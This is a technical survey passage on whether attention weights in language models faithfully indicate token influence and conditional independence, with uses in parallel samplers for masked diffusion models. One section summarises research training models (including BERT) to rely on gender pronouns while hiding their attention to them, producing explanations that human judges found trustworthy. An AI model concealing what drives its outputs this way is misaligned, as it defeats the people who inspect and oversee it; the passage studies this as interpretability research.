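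The models had nevertheless learned the conditional independence. When the cause was visible, changing the value of one effect altered the prediction for the other by no more than the models' usual error. Changing the cause moved the prediction by a total variation distance of 0.56, close to the correct average of 0.60. The order of the two visible tokens made little difference. Since the weights depend only on position, an effect in the first position receives the same weight as a cause there, but only the cause substantially influences the prediction for the remaining effect.

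Mohammadpour and Franke also found that the contributions of the two tokens add up at this point. Changing an effect therefore shifts the averaged vector by the same amount whether the other token is the cause or the second effect. When the cause is known, the parts of the network after attention must remove this shift, so this is an example from a trained network of later layers discarding a contribution.

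These are tiny models trained on an artificial task, and Mohammadpour and Franke caution that the results do not transfer directly to large ones. But in language models, weights often vary with content, as in Gemma's apostrophe head.

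## The dispute over attention as explanation

Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They have mostly discussed large weights, asking, for example, whether a classifier that gives most of its attention to "waste" in a film review rates the review as negative because of that word. The argument for samplers instead relies on the claim that a token with almost no attention had no effect. Only some of the experiments in this dispute apply to small weights as well as large ones.

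Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model made its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Highlighting the word "waste" to explain why a model classified a review as negative is plausible, but it is not faithful if the model relied on the review's length. When a sampler uses attention weights to decide which tokens are conditionally independent, the weights need to be faithful, whether or not people find them convincing.

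According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), much current work assumes that a large attention weight from one token to another means the second meaningfully influences the first.

### Attention and influence in current language models

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares how much attention each token in a document receives with how much the token influences the output. Its attention measure takes vector lengths into account, as in norm-based analysis, and combines the results over all heads and all positions that attend to the token. Its influence measure uses the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output score with respect to every input vector.

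In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two rankings of tokens had an average correlation of 0.64 over 85 documents, after the researchers removed the effect of each token's position. Without the vector lengths, the correlation was 0.53. When they compared the attention in one document with the influence in another, the correlation was only 0.02.

Some of this agreement follows from the architecture. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to the vector at $j$ is the weight on $j$ times a learned matrix, so small weights go with small direct derivatives. The experiment shows that this relation partly holds in a whole network, where influence also travels indirectly. But as in the earlier softmax example, derivatives can miss the effect of replacing a token.

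A further comparison suggests that much of the agreement between attention and influence comes from the text. Maiorca and colleagues averaged the attention profiles of 67 language models, which were similar to one another, and compared the average with influence in Mamba, a type of model that has no attention. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.47 for four Mamba models, almost as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a Transformer. Different models probably rely on similar words because they learn to predict similar texts. The profiles help to identify important words, but they combine all the positions that attend to a token, so they don't show whether one particular blank affects another, and a sampler needs that information.

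Other recent work also suggests that attention contains useful but incomplete information about influence. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removed tokens from mathematics problems and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. A score that combines attention with the length and direction of each token's contribution identified important tokens better than raw attention did in every model and at every removal rate tested.

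*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based methods had been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Because heads have different roles, it learns a separate coefficient for each head from experiments that delete tokens, and its results are comparable to those of deletion itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also treats heads separately. It predicts the effect of blocking part of an image from each head's average attention to that part, using 1,152 averages for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Both methods must measure influence before learning which heads matter, whereas DAPD weights all heads equally in the layers it uses.

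### What an attention weight meant in the early experiments

The experiments that began the dispute used much smaller models. As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, most of them tested models that classify texts, not models that generate them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, or state, $h_t$ at each word. A single attention layer then averages the states, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction:

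$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the learned parameters of the classifier, and $\sigma$ converts its score into a probability.

Each state may contain information from every word in the text. A weight of zero on the state at "waste" removes that state from the average, but neighbouring states may still contain information about the word. The same is true in the upper layers of a Transformer.

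Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes the word, reruns the model and records the change in the prediction. They repeated the gradient comparison with a simpler model whose state at each word depends on that word alone. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranges cover the two classes of a task:

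| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions that require two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the simpler model, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so a word with zero weight has zero gradient. The lower correlations for the LSTM suggest that mixing information before the attention layer weakens the link between a weight and a word.

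A rank correlation can also be low because a text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but found that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on one dataset. Because the correlations cover the whole ranking, they do not show how often a word with almost no attention had a large effect.

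### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept the LSTM's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. The model gave one negative review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the new weights were almost as different as the measure allows. In the review, the search moved attention from "waste" to "was" with practically no effect on the prediction.

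This is mainly an objection to large weights, since a heatmap that highlights "waste" is no better supported than one that highlights "was". It also casts doubt on small weights. The state at "was" could support a negative prediction, presumably because it already contained information from other words. Such a model could therefore give the state at "waste" no weight and still use the word. One exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights often changed the prediction.

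Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second experiment. The model calculates its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one valid explanation among several, so finding an alternative does not make it false.

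To find out whether one model could produce such weights for every text, they trained a second LSTM to imitate the predictions of the first while using different attention. It minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different weights. They measured the difference in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. On film reviews, the new model reached a divergence of 0.41 with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Raising the divergence to 0.69 lowered the score only to 0.888. On the diabetes task, however, a divergence of 0.69 reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.645.

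This result bears on whether zero attention to a word means that the word has no influence on the prediction. Whether replacing a word changes a prediction depends only on the output the network gives for each input. If two networks gave the same output for every possible text, the same words would influence both, even if their small weights fell on different words. A small weight could then reliably indicate no influence in at most one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter come close to this situation, but they matched predictions only on texts from a dataset, not on versions with words replaced.

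Their other tests were more favourable to attention. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it the LSTM's attention weights. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights, 0.503 with weights from the imitating model, and 0.404 with equal weights. The pattern was similar for film reviews, though on the anaemia task the imitating model's weights worked as well as the original ones. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

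"Attention is not not Explanation" also found that some of the tasks used in "Attention is not Explanation" were poor tests. On two news datasets, fixing all the attention weights at the same value lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the model hardly needed its attention layer. Retraining with eight different random starting points produced very different weights for patients without diabetes. In such cases, large differences between the original and alternative weights are less surprising.

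### Removing the most attended states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the easier question of whether attention ranks the *states* by importance, regardless of which words those states contain. They trained models to classify reviews and questions into five or ten classes, set selected weights in the last attention layer to zero, and scaled up the others to sum to 1. They then reran only the classifier.

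Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. When it did not, the two states' weights tended to be nearly equal. But the effects were often small. In the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset.

Serrano and Smith next removed states from highest attention weight to lowest until the predicted class changed. If attention were the best guide to which states matter, no other order would need fewer removals. Yet in 10 of the 16 models whose states mix information from several words, ordering by gradient required fewer removals than ordering by attention for more than half of the texts. Many predictions changed only after "digging deep into the small attention weights".

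If the predicted class changes only after many states are removed, the states may contain the same evidence, so the late change does not prove that the small weights mattered in the original computation. Suppose three states have weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 and all favour the class "sport". After the first is removed, the second receives a weight of 0.9, and after the second is removed, the third receives a weight of 1. The prediction stays "sport" throughout, although the third state originally supplied only 1% of the average. The example also illustrates why a sampler needs weights to stay negligible after it fills the blanks.

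The amount of mixing also made a large difference here. When each state depended only on nearby words, the prediction changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent network. When each state depended on a single word, the prediction changed after far fewer removals, and ranking the states by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

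The most direct evidence about small weights comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. If $m$ is the total attention on those words, they added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 3.5 when the words receive 97% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%. In one task, the model had to classify biographies as describing a man or a woman. The researchers had assigned these labels from the pronouns alone, so perfect accuracy was possible only by using them. Every model reached 100% with ordinary training. The table shows what happened with the penalty at $\lambda = 1$:

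| Model | Accuracy without pronouns | Attention to pronouns, no penalty | Attention to pronouns, with penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention directly over words | 66.8% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 63.3% | 96.8% | below 0.000001% | 100% |
| BERT (penalty on the highest head) | 72.8% | 99.7% | below 0.0001% | 99.8% |

After training an LSTM to classify biographies, Pruthi and colleagues set its remaining attention to pronouns to exactly zero, and it still classified over 99% of them correctly. The recurrent connections had already passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring states, so in this case even an attention weight of exactly zero was no evidence that a word had no influence.

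The model with attention directly over words could not do this. Instead, its vectors for the pronouns became longer, which offset their small attention weights, so its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers set those weights to zero.

BERT is the closest of the three to a language model. The researchers blocked attention between pronouns and other words in every layer, but let the special token from which BERT makes its prediction attend to both. They penalised that token's attention to the pronouns. They do not specify whether they did so in every layer, so the token may have collected information from the pronouns in a layer without the penalty. BERT seems unlikely to have compensated only by lengthening the pronouns' vectors, because at an attention weight of one in a million, a pronoun's vector would have to be about a million times as long as the others to contribute equally.

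The same training worked on tasks that produce a sequence. When a recurrent model learned to reverse a list, attention to the correct input item fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%. A model without attention reached 84.1%. The penalised model sometimes attended one or two positions away from the correct item, where the neighbouring state contained the information it needed. The method did not always succeed, and the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when it had to judge the sentiment of a review while hiding its attention to the whole review.

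Pruthi and colleagues also showed that an unfaithful explanation can seem plausible. They trained models to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using biographies in which gender was a helpful clue. Three graduate students then judged from the attention weights whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated explanations at 2.67, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

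These results refute the idea that the network's architecture guarantees that attention weights reveal dependence. They are not evidence that attention weights between dependent tokens are usually small in language models, because ordinary training has no such penalty.

### Measuring importance from input to output

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone who wants a faithful ranking of input words should use attention. Attention weights describe only one point in the computation. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, measure the relation between the input words and the final prediction, so they usually account for the whole computation between the two.

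Gradient and occlusion methods measure different things. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, while multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the present input contributes. If the output is $5x$ and $x$ is 0, the sensitivity is 5 but the contribution is 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, which helps when the gradient at the actual input is close to zero. Occlusion removes each word in turn and reruns the model.

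Attention weights require no extra computation because the model already computes them. Bastings and Filippova reply that gradients need only one additional backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each word. Of these methods, occlusion comes closest to providing the information a sampler needs, because it replaces a word completely instead of changing it slightly.

Attribution also has limits. Removing a word may produce text unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. This should be less of a problem in masked diffusion models, which learn from texts with many blanks. A more basic limit is that scores for individual words cannot represent every interaction between them, so low scores for two tokens do not establish that a sampler can ignore the interaction between them.

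Bastings and Filippova do not dismiss attention as a research subject. They note that it may matter more than text classification results suggest, because random weights hardly affect some classifiers but equal weights make machine translation substantially worse.

### A proposal to repair attention weights

The early dispute rested mainly on experiments, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support. Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher tried to give the defenders of attention theoretical support in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They hold that an explanation is faithful only if the prediction would have differed without the factor it names. Attention weights fail this test when other weights give the same prediction. Naim and Asher therefore adapt the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues, which removes the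 part of the weights that makes no difference to a head's output.

As before, let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix. Naim and Asher add a column of ones to $T$ and project each position's attention weights onto the space spanned by the columns. The projected weights, which they call efficient attention, give the same head output as the original weights and sum to 1. Any two sets of weights with the same head output have the same efficient attention. This part of the argument is correct, and it eliminates alternatives that differ only in ways that don't affect the output.

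They also claim that efficient weights are never negative and can therefore be read as proportions. A small example contradicts this. Suppose that three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2:

| Attention weights | Efficient attention | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.82, 0.33, −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.13, 0.07, 0.80 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 1.67 |

The third weight in the first row is negative. The mistake is in a proof by induction, which drops one weight and then applies a result for weights that sum to 1, even though the remaining weights no longer sum to 1.

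The second row matters more for samplers. The first token has an efficient weight of zero, but raising its value from 0 to 3 while keeping the actual weights the same would increase the output by 0.4. A zero in efficient attention is therefore not a reliable sign that a token has no direct influence. The opposite error is also possible, as in the earlier example, where a token had an actual weight of zero but an efficient weight of ⅓.

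The argument also leaves a gap between a head's output and the model's prediction. Different efficient attention does imply a different head output, but the classifier may turn both outputs into the same prediction. Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, looked for alternative weights that preserved the prediction, so these need not have the same efficient attention as the originals.

Naim and Asher tested their proposal on the one-attention-layer models from the earlier dispute. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra implies. To show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. The predictions changed, but this is unsurprising because softmax weights always add up to 1, while the new weights for a 179-word review add up to 178. The experiment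 doesn't show whether predictions would also change between two sets of weights that a model could actually have.

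## From an unchanged prediction to conditional independence

If filling blank $j$ with a certain word leaves the prediction at $i$ unchanged, the two tokens are contextually independent at that word. Conditional independence requires the prediction to stay unchanged for every word that could appear at $j$. It also depends on which other tokens are known, and it requires a joint distribution, which a model's separate predictions may not define.

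### Every word, or only the word drawn

Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, define a measure that covers every word. It is the expected total variation distance (TV) between the prediction at $i$ before and after the sampler reveals the token at $j$:

$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(x_i \mid \text{visible text}),\; p(x_i \mid \text{visible text}, x_j)\big)\big]$$

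The average is taken over the words the model might draw at $j$, each weighted by its probability. $D_{ij}$ is zero only if none of them changes the prediction. In the capital example, $D_{ij}$ is 0.5 because either country changes the probability of "Paris" by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 or 0.

A sampler that tests the word it has drawn does not need the tokens to be independent. In the earlier example of a coin toss $X$ that is fair only when $Y$ is "a", the sampler could draw both tokens at once, keep the toss if $Y$ came out as "a", and otherwise redraw it with $Y$ filled in. Every combination would then appear with the right frequency, because the decision to keep the toss depends on $Y$ and not on how the toss came out. With two blanks and an exact test, an unchanged prediction is therefore enough to fill both.

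Attention weights cannot fill this role in DAPD. The sampler reads them while $j$ is still blank, so a low weight would have to be reliable for every word $j$ might receive.

### Which other tokens are known

Suppose a text has three blanks, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, $b$ copies $a$, and $c$ copies $b$. Once $b$ is known, $a$ provides no further information about $c$, so the dependency graph has no edge between $a$ and $c$. But while $b$ is blank, $a$ and $c$ are fully dependent, and a sampler that fills both independently from the same run will make them differ half of the time.

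As noted earlier, DAPD accepts this risk to save computation and because Kim and colleagues consider purely indirect dependence negligible in natural language.

Indirect dependence does fade when the links are loose. If each token copies the one before it with a probability of only 0.9, tokens $d$ steps apart agree with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.8^{\,d})$$

This value is 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at ten, which is close to the 0.5 for independent tokens. When the links are exact, as when a program repeats a variable name, dependence doesn't weaken with distance.

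Knowing more tokens can also create dependence. Kim and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which five tokens, $X_1$ to $X_5$, are independent random digits from 0 to 2. Four further tokens are sums of neighbours modulo 3, $Y_i = (X_i + X_{i+1}) \bmod 3$. The true graph has twelve edges, three for each sum. One of them joins $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are independent until $Y_1$ is known.

When all nine tokens are blank, every pair is independent, even a sum and either of its parts. An exact pairwise test would therefore find no dependence, yet a sampler that filled all nine tokens at once would satisfy the four sums with probability only 1/81. The graph is the safer guide here, but it can also fail. Suppose the sampler has filled the four sums first, which is harmless because they are independent of one another. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ share no edges, but any one of them now determines the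 other two, so filling all three at once succeeds with probability only 1/9.

DAPD would avoid this mistake because it prioritizes blanks with many strong connections. With the true graph and equal confidence at every blank, it would start with either $X_2$ and $X_4$ or a set that includes $X_3$, and could finish in three runs without an error.

### Effects that appear only in sets

The sums illustrate a wider problem, which is that the effect of a set of tokens can't always be inferred from the effect of each token alone. The simplest case is a text that contains two unknown whole numbers and their sum, where only parity matters and each of the two numbers is equally likely to be odd or even. Knowing that one number is odd doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd, but knowing the parity of both numbers determines it.

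Two pieces of evidence can also cancel each other out. Suppose a film review is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the verdict fills a blank near the end. The word "wonderful" is four times as likely to appear in a positive review as in a negative one, "dull" is four times as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one, and the two words are independent given the verdict. "Wonderful" alone raises the probability of a positive verdict to 0.8, "dull" alone lowers it to 0.2, and together they leave it at 0.5.

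| Tokens revealed | Probability that the sum is odd | Probability of a positive verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only the second | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

Methods that add up pairwise effects fail on parity. Ringel and colleagues' sampler, DEMASK, fills blanks together as long as the sum of their $D$ values stays below a limit. To prove that this also limits the total error, they assume that several tokens together never influence another by more than the sum of their separate influences. Parity violates this assumption, because the sum is 0 and the joint influence is 0.5. They report that the assumption holds in practice on a dataset of instructions and answers. DEMASK also adds a blank to the group only if the probability of its most likely word exceeds a confidence threshold, which would usually exclude blanks as uncertain as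 those in the parity example.

PUNT tests blanks against groups of tokens, so it can detect parity, but only if one run fills two of the three related tokens and checks the third. With four blanks ranked by confidence, the first run fills ranks 1 and 2 and checks ranks 3 and 4. The second fills ranks 1 and 3 and checks ranks 2 and 4. Suppose the two numbers and their sum are at ranks 2, 3 and 4, and rank 1 is unrelated. Neither run fills two of the related tokens, so PUNT accepts all three and gets the sum wrong half the time.

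Independence stability holds in this example, since every subset of a set that leaves a prediction unchanged also leaves it unchanged. Yet rank 4 is independent of rank 2 and of rank 3 separately, but not of the two together. Independence stability therefore doesn't guarantee that the tokens PUNT accepts are contextually independent, contrary to what Azangulov and colleagues conclude.

Cancelling evidence violates independence stability in the true probabilities, so even a perfect model would not avoid the problem. Suppose the blank for "wonderful" ranks first, the blank for "dull" second and the verdict third. In its first run, PUNT fills in both words and keeps the verdict, whose probability has not changed. In the second run, it fills in "wonderful" and the verdict and checks "dull". The probability of "dull" changes, so PUNT may drop it. If it does, it writes "wonderful" with a verdict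 drawn at 50/50, although the correct probability of a positive verdict given "wonderful" alone is 0.8.

### What a blank can pass on

The vector at a blank depends only on the visible text and on which positions are blank, so it cannot contain a word that the sampler has not yet drawn. Even an attention weight of 0.9 from blank $i$ to blank $j$ therefore transmits only the network's internal state at $j$, not the word that will be drawn there.

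In the capital example, that state might represent "France or Britain, equally likely". The network could use it to predict "Paris" and "London" at 50% each for the second blank, but it does not have to. Attention between blanks describes how the network computed its separate predictions, and those predictions are compatible with many joint distributions.

The weights may still be informative if positions whose likely words help with a prediction also tend to be positions whose actual words matter. This tendency is learned, and only measurement can show how reliable it is. Ringel and colleagues trained new query and key matrices on the model's final vectors to predict measured values of $D_{ij}$, rather than relying on this tendency and reading the model's own attention weights.

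### When the predictions fit no joint distribution

A masked model provides only predictions for individual blanks in various contexts. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain by counting why these need not fit together. For texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L - 1$ free numbers. Even if the model only ever predicts one blank at a time from all the other tokens, it specifies

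$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

numbers. With two tokens and a vocabulary of two words, that is four numbers for a joint distribution that has room for three. A left-to-right model specifies exactly as many as a joint distribution needs, so its predictions can never contradict one another in this way.

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example of such a contradiction. A model predicts "yes" at the second of two blanks with probability 0.9 and, given that "yes", predicts "yes" at the first with probability 0.9. In the opposite order, both probabilities are 0.1. A sampler therefore produces "yes yes" 81% of the time if it fills the second blank first, but 1% of the time if it fills the first blank first.

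Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in the same sentence. If a joint distribution exists, then

$$\frac{p(\text{cats} \mid \text{brown})}{p(\text{dogs} \mid \text{brown})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{brown} \mid \text{dogs})}{p(\text{white} \mid \text{dogs})} = \frac{p(\text{brown} \mid \text{cats})}{p(\text{white} \mid \text{cats})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{cats} \mid \text{white})}{p(\text{dogs} \mid \text{white})}$$

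because both sides equal the probability of "brown cats" divided by that of "white dogs". The researchers used seven of the eight probabilities to calculate the remaining one and compared it with the model's own value. Over 7,431 such sets, the two typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 in the smaller version of RoBERTa and 2.2 in the larger one. They describe their method of choosing the word pairs as somewhat unprincipled, so the exact figures could change with another selection. In UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, two ways of masking the same multiple-choice question led to different answers 14% of the time on average.

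These models are older than the current diffusion models, but *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) cites direct evidence of the same failure in modern masked models. It adds that such a model defines a distribution over texts for each order of revealing tokens, with no one order privileged. *DUEL* (2026) likewise treats a masked diffusion model as a family of distributions, one for each rule for choosing which blanks to fill next.

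*Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) proposes a test for a pair of blanks. The test computes the logarithm of the ratio between a word pair's probability when one blank is filled first and its probability when the other is filled first. The result is zero for every pair of words, in every context the sampler can reach, if and only if the order of filling makes no difference. In the "yes yes" example, the ratio is 81. The paper also proves that an ideally trained model would have no such discrepancies, so they stem from limited capacity, imperfect training and similar causes. Removing them would not make parallel sampling safe, because tokens can depend on each other even under a perfectly consistent distribution, as in the capital example.

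When a model's predictions are inconsistent, it is unclear what independence means. Suppose a model predicts "yes" or "no" at 50/50 for each of two blanks. Filling the second leaves the first at 50/50, but filling the first with "yes" raises the probability of "yes" at the second to 0.9, and filling it with "no" lowers it to 0.1. The influence $D$ is therefore 0 from the second blank to the first and 0.4 from the first to the second. No joint distribution allows this, because independence is mutual. Under a joint distribution, $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$ both equal the total variation distance between the distribution of the pair and the product of its marginals. Ringel and colleagues note that their matrix of influences is generally asymmetric, and exact values can be asymmetric only if the model's predictions are inconsistent.

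Azangulov and colleagues' definition avoids the ambiguity by fixing an order. Each blank's prediction must stay the same when the sampler fills the accepted blanks ranked above it, so the standard is agreement with filling them one at a time in that order. DAPD's graph is undirected and presupposes a single joint distribution. Researchers have tried to construct such a distribution by building a Markov random field from a masked model's predictions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that this field's predictions can differ from the masked model's, even when the masked model's predictions were consistent.

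### Independence in the model and in the data

Tokens can also be independent in a model's predictions but dependent in real texts. A model that has never learned which capital belongs to which country might give "Paris" and "London" a 50% probability each, even after the sampler has written "France". A test such as PUNT's would detect no change in the prediction and allow both blanks to be filled together, and half of the sentences would be false. Filling them one at a time would produce just as many false sentences, because the first word doesn't change the model's prediction for the second. An unchanged prediction can therefore show that parallel filling adds no errors beyond the model's own, but not that the text will be correct.

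The reverse mismatch occurs when a model's prediction depends on a word that is irrelevant in real texts, and it makes a testing sampler slower than necessary. Ideal training would remove both mismatches because the model's predictions would equal the true conditional probabilities.

### Partial correlations from the last layer

Some researchers have derived a dependence structure from attention under explicit assumptions. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, do not treat a zero weight as independence. They compare the whole patterns of attention in the last layer. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, they take the covariance of the layer's outputs to be

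$$C = A A^{\top}$$

so two positions are correlated to the extent that they attend to the same tokens. They then calculate partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after accounting for other positions. For positions $i$ and $j$ and a third position $k$, with correlations $\rho$,

$$\rho_{ij \cdot k} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ik}\,\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ik}^2)(1-\rho_{jk}^2)}}$$

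A partial correlation near zero counts as conditional independence given $k$. Two small examples show how this differs from reading the weights directly. In both, $i$ and $j$ give each other no attention:

| Attention pattern | Correlation of $i$ and $j$ | Partial correlation given $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ and $j$ each attend equally to themselves and $k$; $k$ attends only to itself | 0.5 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ attend only to themselves; $k$ attends equally to all three | 0 | −0.5 |

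The first pattern corresponds to a common cause, such as a country that determines both a capital and a currency. The second corresponds to a common effect, such as a sum whose parts become dependent once the sum is known. On this reading, two tokens with an attention weight of zero between them may be independent or dependent, depending on what else is known.

Rohekar and colleagues use the partial correlations to construct a set of possible causal graphs for a single text. Their theorem that the true graph is in this set assumes that a causal model generated each text, that each output vector uniquely identifies its token, and that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph. This last assumption, called faithfulness, excludes parity, where the sum depends on the two numbers together but is independent of each one alone. The calculation also treats the relations as linear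 with normally distributed noise, because without these conditions a partial correlation of zero does not generally imply independence.

The formula for $C$ is also a weak point because it requires the value vectors of different tokens to be uncorrelated and equally variable. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem here, which concerns the shape of a distribution and does not make tokens uncorrelated. Two occurrences of the same word, for instance, are likely to have similar value vectors. The method also treats earlier layers only as context, so the last layer's weights must reflect whatever structure those layers have captured.

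The experiments used the graphs to find the smallest set of words responsible for BERT's classification of a film review. For reviews of 60 tokens, these sets contained 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use attention weights more directly. This is good evidence that the graphs help locate influential words. The experiments do not directly test the independences, because nobody knows the true graph of a film review.

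Other derivations rest on different assumptions. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) shows that the scores of a single attention layer can represent the graph that generated the data if the probabilistic rules linking tokens are distinct. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) maps attention onto belief propagation, an algorithm in which the nodes of a Markov random field repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours. These nodes are hidden variables, so a missing edge would not directly describe the relationship between two words. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses gradients rather than raw attention weights to recover causal structure, because deep layers mix tokens too thoroughly.

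### Attention weights as couplings between amino acids

The closest match between attention and conditional independence comes from research on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Biologists align many related proteins and look for pairs of positions that have evolved together, since such pairs are often in contact when the protein folds. They commonly describe the aligned sequences with a Potts model, a type of Markov random field that originated in physics. In the form that Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, use, the probability of amino acid $a$ at position $i$ is

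$$p(x_i = a \mid \text{all other positions}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j} J_{ij}\, U_{a x_j}\Big)$$

where $U$ describes how well amino acids go together and the coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how strongly two positions interact. If $J_{ij}$ is zero, $x_j$ drops out of the formula, and the two positions are conditionally independent given all the others.

Rende and colleagues showed that a single layer of factored attention computes the same formula, with attention weights in place of $J$ and values in place of $U$. In factored attention, the weights depend only on the positions and the values only on the tokens. Each weight is therefore the same for every input, which removes the problem of computed zeros. A single layer also has no relays. Training masks one position at a time, so the model always predicts from all the other tokens, as a missing edge requires. A missing coupling appears as a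 very small weight, not an exact zero.

They tested this on 3,000 artificial sequences of length 20 from a known Potts model. Factored attention recovered the couplings and reached the lowest possible prediction error. One layer of ordinary attention, whose weights also depend on the tokens, recovered them only partly and predicted less accurately. Three ordinary layers predicted better than one, but their attention was harder to interpret, even on data with a simple dependence structure, because no single set of attention weights represented the couplings.

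Bhattacharya and colleagues had introduced factored attention for proteins in 2020. According to Caredda and Pagnani (2025), in *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, they traced it back to a generalised Potts model and predicted contacts almost as well as standard methods with far fewer parameters. With several heads, the interaction between amino acids $a$ and $b$ at positions $i$ and $j$ is

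$$J_{ij}(a, b) = \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, V^{h}_{ab}$$

where $h$ numbers the heads and $V^h$ contains the values. Bhattacharya and colleagues predicted contacts from the whole interaction. Caredda and Pagnani found that the attention weights alone, added over heads, were about as accurate across several protein families. Separate training runs gave somewhat different scores, so they combined the results of about 20 runs.

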